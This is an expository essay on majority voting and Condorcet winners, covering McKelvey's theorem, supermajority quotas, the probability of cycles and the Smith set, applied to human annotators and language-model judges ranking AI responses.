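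Charles Plott published an equivalent condition in 1967. If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal, the winner must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideals are in exactly opposite directions from it.

For example, five annotators with ideals at (5, 5), (2, 5), (9, 5), (5, 1) and (5, 8) satisfy the condition. Two of them are directly to the left and right of (5, 5), and two are directly below and above it, so (5, 5) wins. The distances don't matter, so (5, 5) would still win if the annotator at (9, 5) moved to (10, 5). But if that annotator moves to (9, 6), the left and right annotators are no longer in line with (5, 5), which now loses by 3 to 2 to the response (4.9, 5.7). None of the other ideals can replace it as the winner, because each is at the edge of the group. Any move off the line, however small, would have had the same effect, which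 is why almost any change in preferences eliminates a winner of this kind.

*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended the condition to a continuous population. For any range of directions, the share of voters who want to move the option in that range must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range. A large population can come close to this balance, but exact balance would still be a coincidence.

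### Votes that can lead anywhere

Suppose a developer revises a response repeatedly, keeping each revision that a majority prefers to the current version. The first version is at (5, 4). Ana and Ben vote to replace it with (5, 2), and then Ben and Cleo vote to replace that with (9, 4). The next revision is (0, 8), which is 6.3 from Ana's ideal, 10 from Ben's and 5 from Cleo's. Ana and Cleo prefer it to (9, 4), so it wins. Three majority votes have now replaced a Pareto-optimal response with one that all three annotators consider worse.

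Richard McKelvey proved that, almost whenever there is no undefeated option, a sequence of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that are Pareto-dominated. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) covers voters who judge by straight-line distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The Smith set then contains practically the whole space, so it does not help narrow the choice.

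Miller explains the idea of the proof for voters who judge by distance. When every point can be defeated, each loses to some point further from the centre of the group. A sequence of votes can therefore lead outwards as far as we like. Once it has gone far enough, a majority prefers any chosen destination to the current point, so one more vote reaches it.

The theorem implies that whoever chooses which options the group compares, and in what order, has a lot of power in principle. Some political scientists concluded that under majority rule "anything can happen".

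### Why real groups need not wander

McKelvey proved that such sequences exist, but not that real groups follow them. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what someone would need to lead a group to any outcome they liked. That person would have to know every voter's preferences. The voters would have to vote for tiny improvements, such as the one that made (4.9, 5.7) win, which brought one annotator only about 0.01 closer to their ideal. They would also have to vote on each pair without considering later votes, and accept any number of votes on options that might be wildly different from one another.

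The order of votes also matters. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing option in the last vote, so only an option that beats it can replace it. Under that rule, (0, 8) could never replace (5, 4), because it would lose the last vote 3 to 0.

How far each vote can move a group depends on how close the group is to Plott's symmetry. A median line is a line with no more than half the ideals on either side. If all the median lines meet at one point, that point is the winner. Otherwise, we can draw the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If its radius is r, an option beats every option that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre than it is, so no single vote can move the group outwards by more than 2r. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. Its radius is about 1.9, so the limit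 on each outward move is about 3.7, which is hardly a restriction.

The yolk is usually much smaller in larger groups. Miller reports simulations in which several hundred voters with randomly scattered ideals had a yolk with about a quarter of the radius found in most small groups. Majorities in such a group nearly always prefer the option closer to the centre, and reaching a distant point takes many votes that jump back and forth across the space. But the yolk can be large even in a big group if opinions are clustered. In Miller's example of 435 voters split into clusters of 218 and 217, which resembles the US House of Representatives, the yolk is much larger and sits against the inner edge of the bigger cluster. If one voter changed sides, the yolk would move to the other cluster.

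These limits have led to two kinds of reply to the idea that any outcome is possible. One relies on structure in the majority preferences themselves. The uncovered set contains the options that can beat every other option directly or through one intermediate option. It never includes a Pareto-dominated option, and McKelvey showed in 1986 that it lies entirely within 4r of the yolk's centre. Miller's calculations usually put its boundary between 2r and 2.5r from the centre. Several models of electoral competition and forward-looking voting lead to outcomes in this set.

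The other reply is that institutions can produce stability. If Ana, Ben and Cleo must vote on length and caution separately, they end up at (5, 2), and no proposal to change only one of the two can defeat it. This stability comes partly from the procedure, though. A majority still prefers (9, 4) to (5, 2), and describing the same responses by a different pair of qualities could change the result.

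Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, offer another explanation. Voters may not support every small improvement, because they may be unsure what they want or need a good reason to abandon what they have. In the triangle, no alternative to the response (5, 3.7) would bring two annotators each more than about 13% closer to their ideals. If the annotators vote only for changes that bring the response at least 15% closer, (5, 3.7) is undefeated. Crès and Tvede's main theorem implies that a 15% threshold guarantees an undefeated option in two dimensions for any number of voters, and that a 30% threshold does so in any number of dimensions.

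This seems to me the most serious limit on McKelvey's result for annotation, where people often struggle to tell two similar responses apart. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in election surveys, but this is weaker evidence against McKelvey's result because respondents rated a few parties or candidates, not every possible platform.

### Raising the quota

Another way to secure an undefeated option is to raise the quota, the share of voters who must prefer x to y for x to defeat y. In the earlier cycle among nine voters, six preferred A to B, seven preferred B to C, and five preferred C to A. Any quota above five-ninths leaves A undefeated, because C no longer defeats it.

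| Votes required | Defeats | Undefeated options |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A defeats B, B defeats C, C defeats A | none |
| 6 | A defeats B, B defeats C | A |
| 7 | B defeats C | A, B |
| 8 or 9 | none | A, B, C |

Six votes are enough to break this cycle, but a different profile might need more. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found exactly how large a quota must be to guarantee an undefeated option whatever the voters' rankings. With m options, it must be above (m − 1)/m of the votes, which is two thirds for three options, three quarters for four and 90% for ten.

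To see why this is enough, suppose m options form a cycle and more than (m − 1)/m of the voters support each defeat. For each defeat, fewer than 1/m of the voters fail to support it. There are m defeats, so these voters together make up less than the whole group, and at least one voter must support every defeat. That voter would have to prefer each option to the next all the way round the cycle, which is impossible with a transitive ranking. Shorter cycles are impossible for the same reason. Without cycles, we can start at any option, move to one that defeats it, and repeat until we reach one that nothing defeats.

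A cycle can persist even when one option needs two thirds of the votes to defeat another. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any quota above two thirds would eliminate this cycle.

For options in a space of d dimensions, Greenberg's quota is d/(d + 1). This holds if the set of options is convex (it includes everything between any two of its members), closed and bounded, and if preferences are convex and continuous. In two dimensions the quota must again exceed two thirds, because in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, two of the three can always agree on a change.

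The Nakamura number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, connects the two results. A group of voters is decisive if it is large enough to meet the quota, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of decisive groups such that no voter belongs to all of them. When any two of three annotators are decisive, it is 3, because any two pairs overlap but no annotator belongs to all three pairs. A finite list is certain to contain an undefeated option only if it has fewer options than the Nakamura number. In a space of options, the same guarantee requires the number of dimensions plus one to be smaller than the Nakamura number.

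The extra one comes from geometry. When voters judge by distance, a decisive group can agree on an improvement unless the current point lies within the shape their ideals enclose. An undefeated point must therefore lie within every decisive group's shape. By Helly's theorem, a finite collection of convex shapes in d dimensions has a point in common if every d + 1 of them do. If each decisive group contains more than d/(d + 1) of the voters, any d + 1 groups share a voter, whose ideal lies in all their shapes. With Ana, Ben and Cleo, the shapes are the three sides of the triangle, which have no point in common.

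When responses differ in two respects, four annotators always have an undefeated response, a guarantee that three or five annotators lack. This is because a majority of four is three, or 75%, which is above two thirds. Osborne shows that if one annotator's ideal is inside the triangle formed by the other three, that ideal is undefeated. Otherwise, the undefeated response is the point where the diagonals between the four ideals cross. It may only tie with some of its rivals, so it is a weak Condorcet winner and not always a strict one.

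Greenberg's quotas rise quickly towards unanimity, reaching 91% for ten dimensions, but they allow for the worst possible arrangement of voters. With 435 voters in two dimensions, guaranteeing an undefeated point requires a quota of 291 votes. In Miller's two examples of that size, one with voters scattered and one with voters split into clusters, 230 votes are enough. Saari's *The Generic Existence of a Core for q-Rules* works out when undefeated points exist outside highly contrived cases. The answer also depends on the number of dimensions.

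### The 64% rule

In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that a much lower quota, 64%, guarantees an undefeated option and eliminates cycles in any number of dimensions, provided voters' attitudes are similar enough. Their first assumption restricts individual preferences, and it holds when voters rank options by straight-line distance from their ideals. The second is that, across a large population, the density of those ideals is concave over a convex region. Roughly, this means that opinion may have one broad peak but may not form separate camps with a gap between them.

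The undefeated option is the average of the voters' ideals. A rival can attract only voters on its own side of a line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface) that separates it from the average. If ideals are spread evenly over a convex region of d dimensions, any straight cut through the average leaves a fraction of at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the voters on each side. A rival can therefore attract at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d of them.

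| Dimensions | Greenberg's quota, any voters | Quota for evenly spread ideals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% |

The limit in the last column is 1 − 1/e, and the 64% rule is named for this limit, rounded up. If the density is concave but uneven, the average may need the quota listed for one more dimension, but the limit is the same.

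The rule can fail if the assumption about the population does not hold. If a third of annotators share Ana's ideal, a third Ben's and a third Cleo's, two thirds of them will support some change to any response, which is enough to meet a 64% quota. A developer would need some evidence that opinion does not divide into camps like these before relying on the rule.

### What a higher quota protects

Raising the quota can only remove defeats, so every undefeated option stays undefeated and others may become so. For the five annotators whose ideal lengths were 100, 200, 400, 700 and 900 words, only the 400-word response is undefeated when three votes are required. The 200-, 400- and 700-word responses are undefeated when four are required, and every response on the list is undefeated when five are required.

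When several options are undefeated, something other than the vote has to decide between them, often which one was in place first. Among the 21 voters in the first example, option A lost every contest by 13 to 8, but a two-thirds quota requires 14 votes. If A is already in place, no other option can replace it, even though C is the Condorcet winner. A also cannot replace C if C is in place.

An undefeated option may be unable to defeat any other option. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters, in which a change requires three votes. Four of the options form a cycle, each defeating the next by 3 to 1. Every voter ranks the fifth option third, and it ties 2 to 2 with each of the others. Nothing defeats the fifth option, but a group that starts at one of the other four will never reach it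 by voting.

If the rule requires unanimity, x defeats y only when every voter prefers x to y, so with strict rankings the undefeated options are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the undefeated responses are those on or inside the triangle. The 21 voters could vote out only option D.

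## How often does a Condorcet winner exist?

A group can have a Condorcet winner even if its rankings meet none of the conditions that guarantee one. How often that happens depends on where the rankings come from. The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each voter independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Real people do not form opinions this way, but the model shows how often a winner would exist by chance alone.

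### Counting random rankings

Suppose three voters rank three options, A, B and C. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. As noted earlier, three voters produce a cycle only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC, in any order. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) have a cycle. The other 204 have a Condorcet winner.

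With more voters, the chance of a cycle rises towards a limit of about 8.8%, which Georges-Théodule Guilbaud gave in 1952. The limit can be derived from option A's margins over B and C. A voter who ranks A first adds one to both margins, a voter who ranks A last subtracts one from both, and a voter who ranks A in the middle adds one to one margin and subtracts one from the other. The two margins therefore have a correlation of 1/3. With many voters, they are close to normally distributed, and the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. B and C each have the same chance of winning, and only one option can win, so a winner exists about 91.2% of the time.

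Adding options makes a winner less likely, because it has more rivals to beat.

| Options | No winner, three voters | No winner, very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 48.9% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 68.1% |
| 100 | 74% | 91% |

Impartial culture describes a population that is evenly split on every pair of options, so each contest is close to a tie and chance decides it, however many people vote. Impartial anonymous culture instead treats every way of dividing the voters among the rankings as equally likely, so lopsided electorates are common. Three voters and three options allow 56 such divisions, of which two (3.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, this share approaches 1/16, or 6.25%, and Liu and colleagues got about 6% in simulations. For four options the limit is 16.2%, compared with 17.5% under impartial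 culture, so switching between these two models does not change the answer much.

Other models give very different probabilities of a Condorcet winner. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) showed that the probability can be much lower than under impartial culture, which some authors had suggested was the worst case. Suppose each voter's ranking is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB, and no other ranking occurs. Three voters then produce a cycle whenever their rankings all differ, which happens 22% of the time. With many voters, about a third hold each ranking, and a cycle is almost certain.

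### Few annotators, many responses

Training a language model may involve only three or five annotators per prompt but an almost unlimited supply of responses. This makes it useful to know how often a Condorcet winner exists when the number of annotators, m, stays fixed and the number of responses, n, grows.

Robert May proved in 1971 that under impartial culture, for any fixed number of annotators m ≥ 3, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. About fifty years later, Sauermann found the exact rate for odd m. The probability is proportional to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three annotators and −2/3 for five. If the list becomes 1,000 times longer, the probability falls by a factor of about 32 with three annotators and 100 with five.

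A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. With three annotators, response x is the winner unless some rival is above it in at least two of the three rankings. If x is in about kth place in each ranking, a given rival is above it in two particular rankings with probability (k/n)². There are about n rivals, so about k²/n of them should be above x in both. For there to be a good chance that none are, x needs to be in roughly the top √n places of every ranking. The probability of that is 1/√n for one ranking and n^(−3/2) for all three. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so we multiply by n, and the probability that a winner exists is roughly n^(−1/2).

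With five annotators, a rival has to be above x in at least three rankings to beat it, so it is enough for x to be in the top n^(2/3) places of every ranking. This has probability n^(−1/3) for each ranking and n^(−5/3) for all five. Multiplying by n, the number of responses, gives n^(−2/3).

With three annotators, an exact calculation gives a Condorcet winner about 26% of the time for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000. On long lists, a winner is less likely with four annotators than with three, and the probability falls as 1/n, where n is the number of responses. This is because a response ties with any rival that two of the four annotators rank above it, and a strict winner cannot tie.

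Liu and colleagues extended the rate, up to logarithmic factors, to the Luce model, in which rankings need not be equally likely. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator chooses a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If one response has twice the weight of another, an annotator prefers it two thirds of the time. When all the weights are equal, the model is the same as impartial culture.

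Their proof treats each ranking as a race. Every response gets a random finishing time, which tends to be shorter if its weight is larger, and the annotator ranks the responses in order of finishing. This gives the same probabilities as the Luce model, but the times are independent of one another, so it is possible to count the rivals that finish ahead of x in several races. If the largest weight is never more than a fixed multiple of the smallest, unequal weights change the probability by at most a constant factor and do not change the exponent. Most of the proof deals with cases where x ranks very high with some annotators and low with others.

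As the number of responses grows, a cycle among some of them becomes likely much sooner than the absence of a Condorcet winner. Suppose three annotators each rank 300 responses at random, and we divide the responses into 100 separate triples. Each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none of them does is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%. There is still about a 15% chance that one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows, under both impartial culture and the Luce model with bounded weights.

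### When responses differ greatly in quality

Because the weights are bounded, every new response has at least some fixed chance of being preferred to the best one, however many have come before. A long enough series of responses will therefore include some that beat any given favourite.

Suppose instead that each response has half the weight of the one before it. Annotators still disagree often, since each prefers a response to the next one down only two thirds of the time. But the best response comes first in about half of the rankings, the second best in a quarter, the third in an eighth, and so on. With three annotators, the probability that at least two share a favourite is at least 5/7, or 71%, however long the list is. A shared favourite is the Condorcet winner, so the probability of a winner does not shrink to zero.

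Even when the weights are bounded, the theorem gives little information about lists of realistic length. Its upper bound includes the factor (2B/A)^(2m), where B is the largest weight, A is the smallest and m is the number of annotators. For three annotators, a tenfold difference in weights makes this factor a million times larger than it is with equal weights. Even with equal weights, the bound falls below 100% only when there are about 10^30 responses. However, Liu and colleagues' simulations matched the theorem's rate with only 100 to 400 responses, using a million runs for each setting. Those simulations favoured only one response and gave it at most 1.65 times the weight of the others, so an annotator would prefer it to any given rival at most 62% of the time.

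A second limitation, which seems more important, is that the theorem fixes the size of the panel and lets the list of responses grow. In the Luce model, the population has a Condorcet winner whenever one response has the largest weight, because more than half of the population prefers that response to each of the others. A small panel drawn from the population usually has no winner. Suppose there are 100 responses and 60% of people prefer one of them to each of the other 99, which are equally good. That response has less than a 1% chance of being the Condorcet winner in a panel of three, but it would almost certainly be the winner in a panel of 1,001. If we fix the list and let the panel grow, the probability of a winner in this example goes to one.

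The theorem also requires annotators to draw their rankings independently from the Luce model, except for a few who can have any rankings, even coordinated ones. Liu and colleagues allow fewer than m − ⌈m/2⌉ of these exceptions, which means at most one in a panel of five and none in a panel of three. Annotators who work from the same instructions might not rank independently. If each of three annotators independently has a 70% chance of following a shared guideline that ranks every response, at least two of them will follow it 78% of the time. The guideline's top response is then the Condorcet winner, however many responses there are.

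### What election surveys show

Researchers long disagreed about whether cycles matter in practice. Deemen (2014) reviewed the literature in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* and concluded that the question was "still unsettled". One obstacle was that ordinary ballots do not record full rankings.

Barbaro and Kurella got around this with surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that interviews nationally representative samples after elections. The surveys they used covered 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with 424,413 respondents in total. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

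Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings. A respondent who rated one party above another counted as preferring it, and equal ratings counted as indifference. They put any party a respondent had not rated at the bottom of that person's ranking. They then counted the votes for every pair of parties, treating each country as a single district.

All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, and so did 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The surveys covered an average of between five and six parties or candidates per election, and with that many options, random rankings would leave a quarter to a third of large electorates without a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella found five cycles among the elections' 8,099 sets of three options, whereas random rankings would produce about 710.

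To check whether sampling luck could explain this, they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples for each election. For each sample, they picked respondents at random from the original survey, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the original. If cycles often appear in these samples, a slightly different set of interviews might have produced one. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle.

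The exception was Peru's presidential election of 2011, in which the original sample had a cycle, though 73.9% of the bootstrap samples did not. For some of the elections, the surveys came with weights that correct for groups of voters who are underrepresented among the respondents. When Barbaro and Kurella applied these weights to Peru, neither the original sample nor any of the 10,000 bootstrap samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the bootstrap samples. But in Croatia's 2007 election, the weights led to cycles in 11.4% of the samples.

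Replacing missing ratings with the median rating for that party sometimes changed who won, but had no meaningful effect on the number of cycles. Adding random noise of up to 1.1 points to every rating broke nearly all the ties in people's rankings and produced cycles in more than 5% of the samples in only four elections.

Close results did not often lead to cycles either. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 was the Condorcet winner, but it beat the centre-right VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle could arise if GroenLinks overtook the VVD and the VVD overtook D66. But extra voters who rank the VVD first or last of the three would move its results against both rivals in the same direction, and this cycle needs them to move in opposite directions. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66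 last would move both results as required. Just 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking, since it puts the centrist party last.

This kind of order was common. Across the surveys, the distance between a respondent and a party on the left–right scale accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. But Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to describe the ratings in 34% of elections and three in 49%. So most of these electorates were not arranged on a single line, yet they still had Condorcet winners.

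Some other studies look less reassuring. Barbaro and Kurella report that Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis (2025) examined 196 parliamentary elections and found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority, but at least one weak winner in every election. Exact ties are rare in surveys of this size, so the gap between strict and weak winners probably comes from what counts as a defeat. If a party needs the support of more than half of all respondents to defeat another, indifferent respondents count against any defeat. In the Dutch example, 342 of the 938 respondents preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, so neither party would defeat the other and D66 would not be a strict winner. Treating results within the margin of error as ties would have a similar effect. Either rule would produce many undefeated parties and few strict winners, even without cycles.

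Evidence for particular cycles tends to be weak. In *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2016) found a possible cycle in a poll of 355 Republican voters from spring 2015, before Donald Trump entered the race. Scott Walker beat Jeb Bush by 46% to 42%, Bush beat Ted Cruz by 49% to 40%, and Cruz beat Walker by 41% to 36%. None of the three differences was statistically significant. Barbaro and Kurella list only two national elections for which earlier research found a likely cycle, in the United States in 2016 and Denmark in 1994.

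### What we know about AI responses

There is much less evidence about people who judge AI responses. To see whether annotators' majority preferences produce a Condorcet winner, we need several people to compare the same three or more responses to the same prompt. Most preference datasets are not built this way. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human judgements, each of which picks the better of two long answers to a question. Many of the judgements come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Because these preferences follow the order of the scores, they can't form a cycle, even if the voters' majority preferences do.

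Some suitable data exist, such as the 2,710 elections that Nasipuri and colleagues used, each with five voters and four statements. If the voters had ranked the statements at random, about 376 of the elections (13.9%) would have no Condorcet winner. The real number is probably lower, because the voters agreed more often than they would by chance. Counting the winners directly would be easy and more informative than any of these estimates.

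Several recent studies count cycles in AI evaluation, but their voters are not people. None measures how often a group of annotators has a Condorcet winner.

Jahan and colleagues tested whether language models used as judges contradict themselves. They asked three models to choose between pairs of answers to the same question, and looked for cases where a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Among the sets of three answers where a model's choices could reveal such a contradiction, they found one in 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

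These figures are similar to the 5.6% and 8.8% for random voters, but they measure something different. A single judge who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of triples. A majority of random voters does so less often because each voter's ranking is transitive, which limits the possible results. Majority preferences can still form a cycle when every judge is consistent.

A judge whose answers are consistent within each run of comparisons may still change its ranking between runs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge who picks a random ranking for each run, and answers every comparison according to it, will never produce a cycle. The paper therefore recommends measuring both the number of cycles in each run and the agreement between runs. According to its review of earlier work, cycles are common in language models' judgements,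 and one study found more of them when the items were close in quality.

A single language model can sometimes resemble a group of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They found more intransitivity than a single ranking with random noise could explain, even after controlling for prompt wording and item order. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. This could be a majority cycle among several rankings inside one model, but the researchers say only that the model behaves as if it had several rankings.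 The results are not direct evidence of how often human annotators disagree in this way.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats criteria as voters and language models as the options. It uses results from HELM, an evaluation project that recorded the accuracy, speed and output length of 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Among three of these models on formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

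The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is weak evidence that cycles are common, because there are 1,771 ways to choose three of 23 models, and three random rankings would put about 98 of these triples in a cycle. Their test of 198,702 profiles is a better guide. Each profile combined a small set of models and three to six criteria on one subject. The majority ranking was transitive in 93.65% of these profiles, compared with 66.64% of matching random profiles.

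How often the majority ranking was transitive depended on the criteria. It was always transitive with three measures of accuracy, which largely agree, but in only 80.84% of profiles with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A Condorcet winner can exist even when the ranking is not transitive. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 had a transitive majority ranking, and another 21 had cycles among the lower-ranked models but one model that beat all the others. The remaining 19, or 24%, had no Condorcet winner.

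### Why theory and elections give different answers

The theorems and the election surveys are consistent because they describe different situations. An election has few options, many voters, and opinions that tend to follow a few political divisions. The surveys averaged about 1,700 respondents, enough to reliably detect even a modest majority in the population. The theorems apply to a few independent annotators and a growing list of responses that are never too far apart in quality.

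Training can resemble either case. If three annotators rank four responses, a winner exists 89% of the time even when their rankings are random, and more often if they share some standards. Developers usually collect data closer to this kind, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But a response that wins on a list of four has beaten only three others. To win against everything else the model could have written, it would have to beat an enormous number of responses, many of them small variations of about equal quality.

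Small panels make such close contests hard to judge. If 55% of people prefer one response to another, most of a panel of three will share that preference only 57% of the time, and most of a panel of five 59% of the time. A panel may therefore have no Condorcet winner when the population has one, or choose a winner that the population would reject.

Adding annotators solves this problem only if the population has a Condorcet winner. If people were split equally between Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's ideals, a larger panel would only make the cycle among their three responses more likely to appear.

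## What is left when no option beats all the others?

When the top options form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, but the majority results can still eliminate other options. Suppose the nine voters whose preferences formed the cycle A, B, C also consider a fourth option, D, and all rank it last. D loses to each of the other three by 9 to 0, so the group can rule out D however it deals with the cycle.

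### The smallest set that beats everything outside it

A non-empty set of options is dominant if each of its members beats every option outside the set. The Smith set, or top cycle, is the smallest dominant set. In the example it consists of A, B and C. No smaller set is dominant, because it would leave out an option that beats one of its members.

A dominant set always exists, because the full list of options has nothing outside it and so qualifies. Brandt and Lederer, in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, prove that there is only one smallest dominant set by showing that of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Suppose X and Y were dominant sets and neither contained the other. Then X would have a member x that is not in Y, and Y would have a member y that is not in X. Since X is dominant, x would beat y, and since Y is dominant, y would beat x. Both cannot be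 true, so one set must contain the other, and a finite list of options has exactly one smallest dominant set.

If the Smith set has one member, that member beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner is always the only member of the Smith set, because it forms a dominant set by itself and no non-empty set is smaller. When there are no ties, the Smith set has either one member or at least three. It cannot have two, because one of them would beat the other as well as everything outside the set, and so would be the only member.

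Equivalently, if there are no ties, an option belongs to the Smith set exactly when a chain of victories leads from it to every other option. Among the nine voters, A loses to C, but A beats B and B beats C, so a chain leads from A to C.

To prove this, take a member x of the Smith set and collect x with all the options that its chains reach. Nothing in this collection beats an option outside it, since a chain from x would then reach that option too. With no ties, every option outside must beat everything in the collection. If there were any such options, they would form a dominant set without x, which is impossible because every dominant set contains the whole Smith set. The chains from x therefore reach every option. No chain leads from an option outside the Smith set to a member, because an outsider somewhere in the chain would have to beat a member.

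### Where the set came from, and what ties change

Researchers have reinvented this set several times. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1971. In 1973 the mathematician John Smith proposed that voting rules should respect dominant sets, and Peter Fishburn later narrowed the proposal to the smallest such set. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz called the same set GETCHA.

Schwartz also proposed another set, which differs from the Smith set only when votes tie. A group of options is unbeaten if no option outside it beats any option in it. The Schwartz set contains every option that belongs to an unbeaten group with no smaller unbeaten group inside it. An option outside the Schwartz set may tie with a member of that set, whereas an option outside the Smith set must lose to every member.

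Four voters and three options are enough to show the difference. This example is from Brandt and Lederer, with its two losing options removed.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

A and B tie 2 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 1. No option beats B, so B alone is the Schwartz set. The Smith set contains all three options, because each of its members must beat every option outside it. It must include B, since neither A nor C beats B. It must then include A, because B does not beat A, and C, because A does not beat C.

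The Schwartz set is more useful here because B is a weak Condorcet winner. Brandt and Lederer still prefer the Smith set, because the Schwartz set violates some mild conditions on consistency and strategic voting. The two sets are the same for an odd number of strict rankings. The rest of this section assumes no ties unless stated otherwise.

### Finding the set from the results

An option's Copeland score is the number of other options that it beats. Each member of the Smith set beats every outsider, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders, so every member has a higher score than every outsider. Listing the options from highest to lowest score therefore puts the Smith set at the top, and we only need to find where it ends.

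In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein start with the highest-scoring options and keep adding any option that a current member fails to beat. Summing the scores from the highest down finds the same set. The top k of n options have k(k − 1)/2 contests with one another and k(n − k) with the rest, so their scores total at most k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k). They reach this maximum only if they win every contest with the rest, which makes them a dominant set.

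| Response | Beats | Score | Running total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E, F, G | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | C, D, E, F, G | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| C | A, D, E, F, G | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| D | E, F, G | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| E | F | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| F | G | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| G | E | 1 | 21 | 21 |

The running total first reaches the maximum at C, so the Smith set is A, B and C. It reaches the maximum again at D and at G. These points divide the responses into three layers: A, B and C at the top, D in the middle, and E, F and G at the bottom.

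Liu and colleagues prove that when no two responses tie, the responses divide into layers in exactly one way. Each response beats everything in the layers below it, and each layer is either a single response or a set of responses with a cycle that passes through all of them. We can find the layers by repeatedly finding the Smith set of the remaining responses and removing it.

A layer with several members forms a single cycle because the longest cycle in it cannot miss any member. If a missing response y beat some responses in the cycle and lost to others, then somewhere in the cycle a response that beats y would come just before one that loses to y. Inserting y between them would make a longer cycle. Each missing response must therefore beat the whole cycle or lose to all of it. Chains of victories connect all the members of a layer in both directions, so some missing response that loses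 to the whole cycle must beat one that beats the whole cycle. Inserting this pair into the cycle would again make it longer.

(Liu and colleagues call the top layer the "Condorcet winning set", a name that other authors use for a different idea.)

If every layer has one member, the layers give a complete majority ranking. If there is only one layer, the Smith set excludes nothing. According to Brandt and colleagues, there is almost always only one layer when there are many options and an independent coin toss decides each contest. Even with ten options, the probability is about 96%. The Smith set also excludes nothing in McKelvey's theorem, although real majorities are usually more orderly.

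### Knockouts need a final check

The arithmetic is easy, but collecting the results can be expensive. A list of 64 responses has 2,016 pairs, and a panel of annotators would have to vote on each pair.

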